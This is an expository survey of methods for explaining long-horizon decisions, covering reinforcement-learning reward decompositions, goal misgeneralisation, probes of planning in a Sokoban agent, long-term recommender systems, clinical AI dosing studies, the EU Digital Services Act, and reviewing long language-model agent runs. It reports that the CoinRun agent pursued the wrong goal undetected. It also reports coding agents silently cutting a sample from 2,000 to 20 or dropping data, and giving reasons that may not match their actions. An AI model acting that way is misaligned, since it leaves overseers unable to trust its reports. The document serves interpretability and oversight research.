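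In the submarine game Seaquest, Towers and colleagues compared the agent's expected rewards for firing and for doing nothing. Firing had an expected reward slightly sooner than a similar one for doing nothing, after which the two lists of rewards were almost the same. Learning that an action has no long-term reason behind it would save an operator the time spent looking for one.

Splitting the value by time also allows more specific saliency maps. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the map for the next step's reward highlighted the ball, while the map for the reward 40 steps ahead put more weight on the bricks.

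### Predicting events as well as rewards

A reward 50 steps from now may be hard to interpret even when its timing is clear. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, let the user choose which events to predict. For an action a in state s, their method estimates

Eₕ(s, a) = the probability that the event happens h steps from now, if the agent takes a and then follows its policy

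A rover's operators could choose events such as "drills a core" or "battery falls below the minimum". If the events cover everything that can happen, never coincide and each have a fixed reward, the program can also calculate the expected rewards. For example, a 50% chance of an event worth 20 points contributes 10 points.

The program calculates these probabilities from learned running totals of how often it expects the event within one step, within two steps and so on, with later steps discounted. It learns each total using the total for one step fewer, estimated at the next state. It then subtracts each total from the next and removes the discount. On the drone's lower route, the running totals of reward are 0, 0.95, 1.85, 2.71 and 3.52. The differences are 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81, and without the discount each is 1, the value of one coin.

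Removing the discount magnifies any error in the totals. With γ = 0.95, an error of 0.001 in the difference for step 100 becomes an error of about 0.17. Ruggeri and colleagues' method lets the program learn the totals without discounting, which would avoid this.

The program can learn the running totals from experience gathered by a different policy that explores more, so it can predict what would follow from actions the agent wouldn't normally take. An operator can then compare the agent's choice with her foil. An earlier method by van der Waa and colleagues compared only the most likely future under each choice and needed a complete model of the environment.

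Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi that must pick up and deliver a passenger without running out of fuel. Each move uses one unit of fuel, and one move in ten fails because of traffic. The taxi receives 10 points for the pickup and 20 for the delivery, and loses 1 for each move and 100 for running out of fuel.

They compared two situations that differed by one unit of fuel. With 10 units, the taxi would most likely pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and deliver her at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would probably refuel between steps 4 and 12 and pick her up no earlier than about step 18. A taxi that turns away from a waiting passenger looks broken to an onlooker, but the predicted events show that it is going to refuel and is likely to return for her.

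The rewards showed that under the first plan, a taxi with 10 units of fuel could run out at step 10 if it met enough traffic. Designers who find that risk too high could raise the penalty until the taxi refuels first, so the explanation can help them correct the agent as well as understand it.

In another situation, the taxi's policy was to drive south, although this gave it roughly a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. If it drove east first instead, it would go to refuel, but it would face a similar risk on the way and collect its rewards much later.

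To check the predictions, Ruggeri and colleagues calculated the true probabilities, which is possible in such a small environment. The event with the largest average error, a move, was off by about 0.02 on average. They conclude that the explanations are reliable, but the worst cases were much less accurate. The largest error was about 0.28 for actions the policy had chosen and about 0.78 for actions it hadn't, which is enough to make a near-certain event look unlikely. Foils are usually actions the policy hadn't chosen, so an operator should trust the prediction for her own suggestion somewhat less than the one for the taxi's choice.

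The errors were mostly underestimates, because every estimate starts at zero and rises as the program gains experience. Ruggeri and colleagues label the missing probability "terminated/unknown" in their charts, a sensible precaution. They didn't test whether people understand the charts.

Another limit is that the method gives a separate probability for each event at each step. Suppose a rover has a 50% chance of drilling at step 30 and a 50% chance of a low battery at step 40. The low battery may be a consequence of drilling, or it may happen only when the rover hasn't drilled. The two probabilities are the same in either case, but the operator would want to know which is true before approving the plan.

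### How much a limited horizon can leave out

An explanation that covers a fixed number of steps omits everything after them. Ruggeri and colleagues give a limit on how much value this can be. If no reward is larger than 1, the rewards from step H onwards are worth at most

γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + γᴴ⁺² + … = γᴴ / (1 − γ)

The whole future is worth at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.95 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The omitted part can be as large as this:

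| Steps covered | γ = 0.95 (at most 20 in total) | γ = 0.99 (at most 100 in total) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.6 | 66.9 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 36.6 |
| 300 | less than 0.00001 | 4.9 |

A hundred steps therefore cover nearly all of the possible value for an agent with γ = 0.95, but may leave out more than a third of it for one with γ = 0.99. Agents with a higher γ look further ahead, so they need longer explanations.

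These are worst cases. For an agent that expects a steady stream of rewards, the share of the value that comes after the first H steps is exactly γᴴ. The Atari agents of Towers and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and predicted 40 separate steps, so about 67% of the value of such a stream would fall in the final entry of the list. Forty groups of eight steps would cover 320 steps and leave about 4% in the final entry.

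The rover's choice between an easy photograph and a rock sample shows how a list of expected rewards can fail to explain a decision. The sample was worth 100 points after fifty steps, or about 60 at the moment of choice with γ = 0.99. If the list covered forty single steps and then gave a total for all later steps, the entries for the sample would be forty zeros followed by 60. The operator could see that the reason lay more than forty steps away, but not what it was. If the display left out the final total, the photograph would look like the better choice because it brings 5 points at once.

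Designers can guard against this without predicting further ahead. The agent's ordinary value includes the whole future, so a program can subtract the part that the explanation covers and show the operator what remains. When the remainder is large enough to reverse the comparison between two actions, the explanation stops too early to include the reason for the choice.

### Why a finished value isn't enough

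All of these methods learn something in addition to the agent's values. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that this extra information cannot, in general, be calculated from a finished agent's values.

In their counterexample, an agent starts at a fork. Each branch leads to a second choice, where one action brings a reward of 2 and the other a reward of 1. The agent can get 2 on either branch, so with no discounting, both branches and the starting state have a value of 2. Nobody can tell from that value which branch the agent expects to follow. The proof applies to tasks with more than one optimal policy, but these are common. On an open grid, for example, a robot can usually reach the same place by several routes of equal length.

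Yau and colleagues therefore have the agent keep a second record during training, which they call a belief map. For every state and action, the map H(s, a) holds the discounted number of times the agent expects to be in each later situation. The agent updates the map together with its value, by nearly the same rule:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α(1ₛ,ₐ + γH(s′, a⁺) − H(s, a))

Here a⁺ is the action with the highest value in the next state, and 1ₛ,ₐ is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The only difference from Q-learning is that the agent counts visits instead of adding rewards. Multiplying the map by the rewards exactly equals the value if the map and the value both start at zero, the agent stores both in tables, and taking a given action in a given state always earns the same reward.

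For the rover, the map after "sleep" might contain 0.605 for drilling the sample. Drilling earns 100 points, so this entry accounts for a value of 60.5. If the value came from a small reward at every step, the map would instead contain many small entries.

Simulating a trained agent shows what it will do and what will happen as a result, but not what it expects to happen. Yau and colleagues illustrate the difference with the card game blackjack. They trained one agent on a small, fixed set of past games, and it stopped taking cards too early. Its belief map showed that it stopped because it greatly overestimated the risk of going over 21.

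Ruggeri and colleagues' method can explain a policy after training, but only by gathering new experience in the environment. It predicts what the policy will lead to, whereas a belief map records what the agent expected while it was learning its values. The prediction is more useful to an operator deciding whether to approve an action, and the belief map is more useful to an engineer trying to find out why the agent learned something foolish.

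In a taxi game, the maps at first showed several possible routes overlaid, then a single route as the taxi approached its goal. In one state, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different, equally good routes, which was an actual case of the ambiguity identified in the proof.

Belief maps don't scale well. The taxi game has only 500 states and 6 actions, which makes 3,000 combinations. Each combination has its own map of 3,000 numbers, so the maps contain 9 million numbers in total. Neural networks can approximate the maps, but then the guarantee no longer holds, and Yau and colleagues warn that the explanation could attribute a wrong intention to the agent. They suggest recording human concepts instead of individual states. A chess program could then explain a move as one it expects to lead to a pinned knight.

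### Expecting an outcome and pursuing it

A belief map contains everything the agent expects, including outcomes that are not reasons for its actions. A rover that drives to the ridge expects both to reach it and to wear down its wheels. The rewards help separate the two, since an outcome that earns no reward adds nothing to the value. But many steps that earn no reward are still necessary, such as recharging before the drive.

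*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention in a way that handles both cases. An agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent. In one example, a robot surgeon operates and the patient dies. The robot didn't intend the death, because withholding surgery wouldn't become just as good if it were also certain to kill the patient.

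The recharge passes this test because, if staying idle were guaranteed to fill the battery, the rover could do that instead and still make its drive. The wear on the wheels fails because wearing them down while standing still would not be as good as reaching the ridge. On this definition, an agent that intends a final outcome also intends the intermediate outcomes that help bring it about.

The test is what the agent would do in a changed situation. This matters because an agent can earn its reward throughout training while pursuing a different goal from the intended one. If it then stays competent in new situations but uses its skills for the wrong goal, researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

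The best-known case, published in 2022, is an agent that Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained on CoinRun, a platform game. The agent received its reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent could still avoid the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

None of the decompositions in this section would have revealed this during training. The only reward was for the coin. A list by time would have shown that reward arriving when the agent finished the level, and a chart of events would have shown a high probability of reaching the coin. A belief map would have ended where the coin lay, which was also the end of the level. Each explanation would have been accurate, but an operator would have concluded from any of them that the agent was pursuing the coin.

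An agent whose goal is the coin can be distinguished from one whose goal is the end of the level only when an action can lead to one without the other. Under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, an agent whose goal is the coin would be equally willing to pick it up halfway through the level. The training levels never offered that choice. In levels that do, the agent's predictions might be a useful warning, for example if it still expected a reward at the far end after passing the coin. That would depend on how its predictions generalised to the new levels, and they could go wrong in the same way as its behaviour.

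### Reading a plan from inside the network

Decompositions describe what an agent expects but don't explain how its network chooses an action. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports finding something close to a plan inside one such network.

The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. It can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable many moves before this becomes obvious. The agent learned by trial and error, without a model of the game or a planning algorithm. Even so, it had seemed to plan, because it solved more puzzles when researchers made it wait a few steps before moving.

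Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would track two things for each square: the direction from which it will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each value is up, down, left, right or never. To find this information, they trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that read a network's activations, the numbers it computes. Each probe received only the 32 activations at the network position corresponding to the square.

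The probes predicted the agent's later moves far better than similar probes that saw only the board. The comparison matters because a probe might work out the moves by itself. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing.

The paths also changed as the agent computed. Some grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In one puzzle, the agent first planned a short route that wouldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the predictions became steadily more accurate. The examples of revised routes are suggestive, but they are selected examples, and Bush and colleagues present them as qualitative evidence.

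A network can contain information that it doesn't use, so the paths might have had no influence on the agent's moves. To test this, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short and a long solution, in which the agent would normally choose the short one. While it played, they changed the paths by adding the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. They counted the change as successful if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random patterns of similar strength.

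| Layer of the network | Agent walks the long way: probe's pattern | Random pattern | Agent pushes a box the long way: probe's pattern | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe's patterns worked much better than random ones in every layer, although results for the random patterns varied widely from one pattern to the next. After the change, the arrows on the board also showed the long route. This is stronger evidence that the explanation is faithful than any chart of expected rewards, because the researchers changed the supposed reason and the action changed with it.

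Such a reading could give an operator the steps that a value leaves out. If she asked why the agent had just pushed a box away from the nearest target, the program could show her the box's planned route to another target. This comes close to the causal links in a planner's plan, but it is much harder to obtain. The researchers had to guess what the agent keeps track of, and the information was easier to find because the network's layout matched the board square by square. They found similar evidence in a small version of Pac-Man and in another type of network, but they leave open whether agents learn to plan in less tidy environments.

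A readable plan shows where an agent is heading, which isn't always enough to identify its goal. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin was at the end of the level, so a path to one would also have been a path to the other. Researchers would still have to move the coin to tell the two goals apart, but they could then see from the plan that the agent would run past the coin, without waiting for it to do so.

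## Explaining recommendations made for long-term outcomes

Recommender systems also choose items for their effect on outcomes weeks away. A podcast app may put a show at the top of the screen because it predicts that the listener will still be playing new episodes in two months. A hospital system may suggest a dose for its effect on the patient's chance of survival. The person receiving the advice usually can't inspect the system or run it again, so she has to take much of any explanation on trust.

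### Predicting who will come back

Companies usually train recommenders to predict an immediate response, such as a click, because they collect millions of clicks every day. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes an exception at Spotify, where the system recommends podcasts partly based on how often a listener is likely to return to them over 60 days. Listeners often don't stick with the shows they are most likely to try.

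In principle, the system needs the Q-value of a recommendation, meaning its effect on everything the user later does in the app. Maystre and colleagues compare estimating this to measuring what one unhealthy meal does to a person's lifetime health. They therefore count only later listening to the recommended show, which gives

value = (P₁ − P₀) × [(1 + V₁) − V₀]

Here P₁ is the chance that the user listens to the show today if the app recommends it, and P₀ is the chance if it doesn't. V₁ is the expected number of later days on which she returns to the show if she listens today, and V₀ is the expected number if she doesn't. The 1 stands for today.

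The subtractions remove whatever would have happened anyway. Suppose a user plays the same news podcast nearly every day. Recommending it raises her chance of listening today from 0.85 to 0.90, and listening today raises her expected number of later listening days from 40 to 40.5. Counting today, the recommendation is worth 0.05 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.075 listening days. If the system instead recommends a history podcast she has never heard, the chance that she listens is 0.05, but she would almost certainly not find it by herself, and a first listen leads to 4 more days on average. Recommending it is worth 0.05 × (1 + 4) = 0.25 listening days, over three times as much.

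For unfamiliar shows, P₀ and V₀ are so small that Spotify drops them and uses P₁ × (1 + V₁). Maystre and colleagues checked this by withholding recommendations from some users, who were about a tenth as likely to discover the show selected for them. The system learns V₁ from people who discovered each show anywhere in the app at least 60 days earlier.

Spotify tested the method in A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions of a service. In the first test, each user received one recommendation. For 37% of users, all the methods tested chose the same show. Among the other users, the long-term method increased listening to the recommended show over 60 days by 81% and the number of days with a listen by 32%. However, fewer people tried the show. The second test changed the order of one row of recommendations for nine weeks. In the eighth week, total podcast listening was 1.7%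 higher, and 5.4% more users had found a show they kept listening to.

The 1.7% figure is the better guide to how much people's habits changed, because the 81% covers only the recommended show and could include time that listeners took from other podcasts.

### Judging a new show before the 60 days are up

A show released last week has no 60-day record. The original system assigned all such shows the same default number of return days, so it could not distinguish the ones people would stick with from the rest. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, which predicts the 60-day result from the days observed so far and updates the prediction as more data arrives.

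The method starts with an estimate based on older shows and combines it with the new show's early record, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Suppose listeners return to older shows on 4 days on average, while a new show's first week suggests 8. If the two estimates are equally uncertain, the prediction is 6. After a few more weeks, the new show's record might deserve three times the weight of the starting estimate. If it still suggested 8, the prediction would rise to 7.

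Spotify compared the successor with the original 60-day method in a two-month test on hundreds of millions of users:

| Change per recommendation seen | All shows | Recent releases |
|---|---|---|
| First listens | slightly fewer | nearly 30% more |
| Days with a listen, over 60 days | 7% more | over 50% more |
| Minutes, over 60 days | over 10% more | over 50% more |

Spotify has since adopted the method for podcast recommendations worldwide. The method makes explanation a little harder, because a statement like "Listeners like you keep coming back to this show" would rest on months of evidence for an old show but only a few days for a new one. The system tracks how uncertain each prediction is, so an explanation could include that uncertainty.

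### What other companies count as long-term

Some companies plan only to the end of a visit. *RecoMind* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose videos for a whole viewing session rather than one at a time. In a test on 40 million users, it increased "long watches" (those lasting at least 10 seconds) by 15.81% compared with a method that considered only the next video. The long-term rewards come within the same session. An explanation that cites a "long-term" benefit would therefore need to state the time horizon, because the term can mean anything from minutes to months.

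Others use a proxy, an early measure that stands in for the outcome they want. Pinterest, a site where people save pictures, has tried several. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) trains the recommender to predict whether people will return to a picture they have saved. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited pictures rose by between 0.95% and 1.42%.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) uses "successful sessions", a count of meaningful visits, as a proxy for long-term engagement with Pinterest. The count correlates with how many days people use the site, but this is weak support for the proxy, because people who already love Pinterest probably have more successful sessions and more active days whatever it recommends. The live experiments are better evidence because they found significant gains,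 but they ran for only three to four weeks.

If a company optimizes a proxy, a faithful explanation has to name the proxy. "We think this will keep you inspired for months" would be misleading if the system had only predicted that the user would click on a saved picture within a week.

### Why "because you watched X" misses the reason

Suppose a video service can show a user one of two items. For each item, it estimates the probability that she will click on it and the number of later sessions she will have if the service shows it. It then adds the click probability to 0.2 times the number of later sessions.

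| | Click probability | Expected later sessions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.30 | 4.0 | 0.30 + 0.80 = 1.10 |
| Item B | 0.22 | 4.5 | 0.22 + 0.90 = 1.12 |

The service shows B, with the label "Because you watched X". The label may be true in that watching X raised B's click probability. But the service estimated a higher click probability for A, and a user who reads the label will probably assume that B is the item she is most likely to enjoy now. B came first only because of the later sessions and the weight of 0.2, and the label leaves out both.

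The recommendation also depends on how the service combines the numbers. If the later sessions came only after a click, Spotify's formula would multiply the numbers instead of adding them. A would score 0.30 × 5 = 1.50 and B would score 0.22 × 5.5 = 1.21, so the service would show A.

### Explanations that include the aim

The most direct remedy is to state the objective and its weight. The service could explain that the user is somewhat less likely to click on item B, but that it expects B to bring her back more often. B loses 0.08 on clicks and gains 0.10 on later sessions, which is a reward decomposition as described in the previous section. If the service has overestimated B's later sessions by just a tenth of a session, the items tie.

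Many users would find "we expect this to bring you back" a poor reason to watch something, but that doesn't justify withholding it, because it is the actual reason for the recommendation.

Another kind of explanation describes what would have changed the recommendation. The service would have shown A if any of these had been true:

- a later session counted for less than 0.16
- it expected fewer than 4.4 later sessions from B
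- A's click probability was above 0.32

An engineer can use all three, but the user can act on only the first, and only if the service lets her. She could also use a statement about her own history, such as "without X, you would have seen A", but that too leaves out the aim.

Letting people edit the goal would make the first condition useful. If the user lowered the weight to 0.1, A would score 0.70 and B 0.67, and she would see A. But a slider like this only lets her adjust the balance between two things the company already measures. She may want to finish a language course, or to stop watching by eleven at night. The service could add "finish the course" to its menu, but the new goal would not affect the ranking unless the service had data on which videos help people finish.

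In education, an explanation can show the steps that follow a recommendation, as the course adviser mentioned at the start does. Suppose a maths app recommends an exercise on fractions to a student who asked to learn probability. It could show her that fractions lead to ratios and ratios to probability. She can then object to a particular step, perhaps because she already knows ratios, and the app can shorten the path.

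The path is both the reason for the recommendation and a forecast of the student's progress. If 80% of students who start each of the three steps complete it, only about half will finish all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). A student with an exam next week should know that before she starts on fractions.

An explanation that describes a path to a long-term outcome is faithful only if the recommender used that path to make its recommendation. The maths app can have a model of which skills depend on which others, much like the causal links in a plan. Spotify predicts return days from other listeners' habits, without modelling any steps, so an explanation that a podcast will gradually become part of someone's morning would be made up, even if it sounded plausible.

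Asking users what they want doesn't settle which kind of explanation to use. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes a survey that ter Hoeve and colleagues conducted at Blendle, a Dutch news platform. Users preferred having explanations but didn't particularly mind which kind. A company that relied on such a survey could choose the vaguest explanation and still satisfy its users.

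### Dosing advice in intensive care

Medicine offers better evidence because researchers have measured what doctors do with explained recommendations. The AI Clinician suggests treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It was trained by reinforcement learning on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. For each four-hour period, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

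In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose both doses for a series of patient cases shown on a computer. For some patients, the doctors saw only the medical data. For others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed in similar cases, the AI's suggestion, or the AI's suggestion with an explanation. The researchers measured how much each addition changed the doses compared with those chosen from the data alone.

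| Doctors also saw | Change in fluid (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's suggestions had a statistically significant effect on both doses, while other doctors' prescriptions did not. Adding the explanation made no real difference. The doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at only about 2 out of 5, and those who gave higher ratings didn't follow the explained advice more closely. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that such ratings are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations for clinical experts.

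The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient came closest to the average for her assigned state. This helps show why the system put her in that state, but not why patients in that state should receive a particular dose, or what the dose should achieve. Some doctors said the measurements didn't seem physiologically plausible as reasons. That isn't surprising, since a measurement can be typical of a group without having much to do with its treatment.

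The experiment therefore provides little evidence about explanations that do mention a later outcome. It also measured how much the advice influenced doctors but not whether their decisions improved, because nobody knows the best dose for these patients.

A later study, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), came closer. In it, 38 doctors each treated six simulated patients in a mock ward with a mannequin, while a researcher played the nurse. The screen showed an AI recommendation with four explanations. Two were about consequences. One described in words how much higher the recommended dose's Q-value was than the alternatives', and the other gave the predicted change in short-term mortality. The remaining two listed the most important measurements and the most influential past cases.

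Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with extreme doses. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. If requests for a senior colleague's opinion also count, they caught 92% of the unsafe ones, so about 6 of 76 went through with no check.

The explanations don't seem to have helped much, and the doctors apparently recognised dangerous doses on sight. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors showed that they looked at unsafe recommendations 37% more often than safe ones, but they didn't look more at the explanations or go back to the patient's chart and monitor.

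The doctors in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* probably found it easy to tell safe recommendations from unsafe ones. When other doctors tried the six cases beforehand, 93% of their judgements agreed with the safe or unsafe label. An explanation that predicts the consequences of a dose should matter most when the dose looks reasonable and the harm comes later, but the study didn't include such cases. Every recommendation also came with explanations, so there was no comparison group without them. The researchers made up both the recommendations and the explanations, so the doctors could not have learned anything about a real system's reasons by reading more carefully.

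### Informing people or persuading them

An explanation that influences people more isn't necessarily better. Nagendran and colleagues discuss an experiment outside medicine by Shafti and colleagues, in which people moved further towards an AI's advice when it came with an explanation, regardless of the explanation's quality. In a study of a tool for choosing psychiatric medication, explanations didn't protect clinicians from deliberately poor advice. Bad advice can be hard to resist in any case. Only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with a wrong AI answer to a dermatology problem.

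These studies suggest a way to tell whether an explanation informs people or only persuades them. Suppose people accept 60% of recommendations without an explanation. If the explanation raises acceptance to 75% for good and bad recommendations alike, it has only persuaded them. If acceptance rises to 75% for good recommendations and falls to 40% for bad ones, the explanation has helped them judge. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases if they test only good recommendations, and neither can a company that measures only clicks.

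Companies routinely test small changes in wording. If a video service tried several labels and kept the one with the most clicks, it would select for persuasion even if every label was true and nobody meant to mislead. For example, "because you watched X" and "because we expect this to bring you back" could both be true of item B, but the first would probably get more clicks.

Bad recommendations are also harder to identify when they are made for long-term outcomes. Spotify's measure counts a podcast recommendation as a failure if the user tries the podcast and never returns, but as a great success if she listens every night for two months, even if she wishes she had slept instead.

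### Whose long term?

The user's interest and the company's often coincide. Someone who returns to a podcast 20 times probably enjoys it, and the number of days they return is a better sign of this than a single click. But counting those days can't distinguish a habit the user values from a compulsive one, and companies have reasons to want both.

In Spotify's first test, editors chose the available shows in advance, and all of them were original and exclusive to Spotify. The system then found the best match for each listener within that set. "We think you'll stick with this show" would have explained the ranking accurately, but the listener would not have learned that the company had considered only its own exclusives.

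The conflict is clearer when the objective is money. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that learns the lasting value of the relationship between a viewer and a host. The company behind the video app Kuaishou deployed it on a live-streaming service where viewers send gifts to hosts. The stated aim was to optimize the platform's revenue, which rose by 38.64%. In a separate test on short videos, weekly retention (the share of users who come back) rose by 0.021%, which the paper presents as a large gain at that scale.

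When an app puts a familiar host at the top of a viewer's feed, the ranking reflects both what she likes and how much she is likely to spend. She might assume it reflects only her tastes. An explanation that mentioned only her viewing history would hide the role of her expected spending, which is the part of the objective she has most reason to question.

### What Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires

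The European Union's Digital Services Act sets some minimum requirements. According to the official text from the Council of the EU, Article 27 requires an online platform to describe the "main parameters" of its recommender systems in its terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options for changing them. The description must explain why the platform suggests certain information to users. It must include at least

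- the criteria that matter most in determining what the platform suggests
- the reasons for the relative importance of the parameters

If a platform offers several ways of ranking content, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the interface where the ranking appears. The rule exempts small companies. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the rule also doesn't cover search engines or require platforms to disclose every parameter.

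For the video service above, this would presumably mean disclosing that expected later sessions are a main criterion and explaining why they count for as much as they do. An honest explanation would have to mention the company's interest in bringing people back. The service would not obviously have to publish the weight of 0.2, and the article does not require it to tell the user that B scored 0.02 higher than A, or that the user was more likely to click A.

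Other parts of the same law require more specific explanations. Article 26 requires platforms to let people find out, directly from an advertisement, who paid for it, the main parameters used to target them, and how to change those parameters where that is possible. Article 17 requires a platform that demotes a person's post for breaking its rules to give that person a statement of reasons. For an ordinary recommendation, Article 27 requires only the general description in the terms and conditions, so a listener can learn more about why she sees an advertisement for a podcast than about why the app recommends one.

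Article 27 doesn't require platforms to offer a choice of rankings. According to a European Parliament summary, very large platforms must offer recommendations that are not based on profiling the user. This changes the data used for the ranking, but not necessarily its aim. In Spotify's first test, one group's recommendations used each show's average number of return days, which was the same for every listener. A platform could rank shows by that average alone, without profiling anyone, and still optimize for return visits.

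The Act's best-known enforcement cases rest on other articles. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, analyses the first fine, €120 million against the social network X. The violations concerned deceptive design, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The deceptive design was X's blue tick. It had once meant that the company had confirmed an account's identity, but paying subscribers could now get it, and their replies also ranked higher. A reader who saw such a reply near the top could easily take its position as a sign of trustworthiness when it resulted from a payment. The Commission treated the tick as a breach of Article 25, which forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. A misleading explanation of a recommendation might breach the same article.

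In July 2026 the Commission fined the marketplace AliExpress €550 million, then the largest penalty under the Act. Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures* (2026) reports that AliExpress had failed to assess and reduce the risk from illegal products and had overlooked how its recommender promoted them.

TikTok's "For You" feed has become a test case for the long-term effects of engagement-based recommendation. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (2026), the European Commission objects that the more users interact with one type of video, the more of it they get, even when the videos are about sadness or body image. The findings concern how TikTok assesses and reduces the risk this poses. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to redesign the feed and the company calls the findings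 inaccurate.

These cases give platforms little guidance on how specific an Article 27 description must be. A sentence such as "we recommend videos similar to those you have engaged with" would quite accurately describe the behaviour the Commission objects to in TikTok's feed, but a user who read it would not know that the result could be weeks of videos about sadness.

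## How language-model agents account for long tasks

A language-model agent works on a task by choosing an action, such as searching for papers or running code, and reading the result before it chooses the next one. It also writes about its work in ordinary language as it goes, which seems to make it much easier to explain than an agent that produces only values. But there may be hours of text to read, and the reasons the agent gives may not be the ones that led to its actions.

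METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, listing its horizon as at least 16 hours and noting that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

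The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent takes. Agents usually work several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so someone who leaves an agent running for an afternoon could return to find work that would have taken an expert two days. METR gives debugging a complex system as a typical long task. Each fix reveals new problems, which make sense only to someone who knows what the agent has already tried.

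### Coming back to a finished run

Suppose an engineer on the rover team asks an agent one evening to find out why the battery drains faster than the power model predicts. The next morning she has 40 charts, 12 scripts and a report that attributes the drain to the radio. At some point the agent dropped all the sols with missing temperature readings. Those were the coldest sols, when heating uses the most energy, so dropping them made heating look less important than it was. The report is accurate about the remaining sols. To judge it, the engineer has to find the decision to drop the others among several hundred steps.

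Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who have this problem regularly. All of them used AI coding agents daily or almost daily, on runs that lasted from under 30 minutes to more than 19 hours. They took from half an hour to more than two hours to make sense of a run.

All 12 found it difficult to reconstruct what the agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 when the experiment called for 2,000. Another traced an invalid experiment to a single wrong "if" statement, and caught it only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious. A third checked that the agent had followed the agreed plan, but later found an error in how it had carried the plan out. Written plans didn't prevent these problems, because they left many choices open.

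Asking the agent for a summary helps when a person knows what to ask about. The engineer could ask "Did you exclude any data?", but only if she already suspected it had.

Some of the researchers had built their own remedies. One kept the research objectives in a file that the agent had to consult at every review, and drew a table by hand with brain areas as rows, stages of the experiment as columns, and a verdict on the hypothesis in each cell. All the participants said they delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant to their question. One participant became less willing to hand over long tasks after missing some bad decisions.

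### Goals, decisions and artifacts

From these interviews, Suh and colleagues concluded that a person needs to understand a run at three levels. (An artifact is anything the run collects or produces, such as a paper, a hypothesis or an experiment.)

| Level | What the person asks | In the battery example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What was the run for? | To explain the extra drain |
| Decision | What did the agent choose, and what did it set aside? | Drop the sols with missing temperatures; stop investigating heating |
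| Artifact | What did the run produce? | The charts, scripts and report |

The links between levels matter as much as the levels. The engineer should be able to start from the chart that attributes the problem to the radio, find the decision that shaped the chart, and ask whether that decision served the goal.

The Atlas system displays the run as a tree with the research goal at its root. Each node below it is one turn of the agent's work. Branches show the directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, along with its recorded reasons. In the battery example, the agent might pursue the radio as a cause, defer battery ageing because it needs older data, and rule out heating because it had no clear effect. Clicking a node opens a card that describes what the agent did, which artifacts it used or produced, and how the step was supposed to advance the goal.

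The artifacts have their own display, which users can arrange as a list, timeline, table, two-axis plot, graph of relationships or clusters by topic. Each arrangement suits a different question. For example, a table makes it easy to compare methods, while a graph shows which experiment tested which hypothesis.

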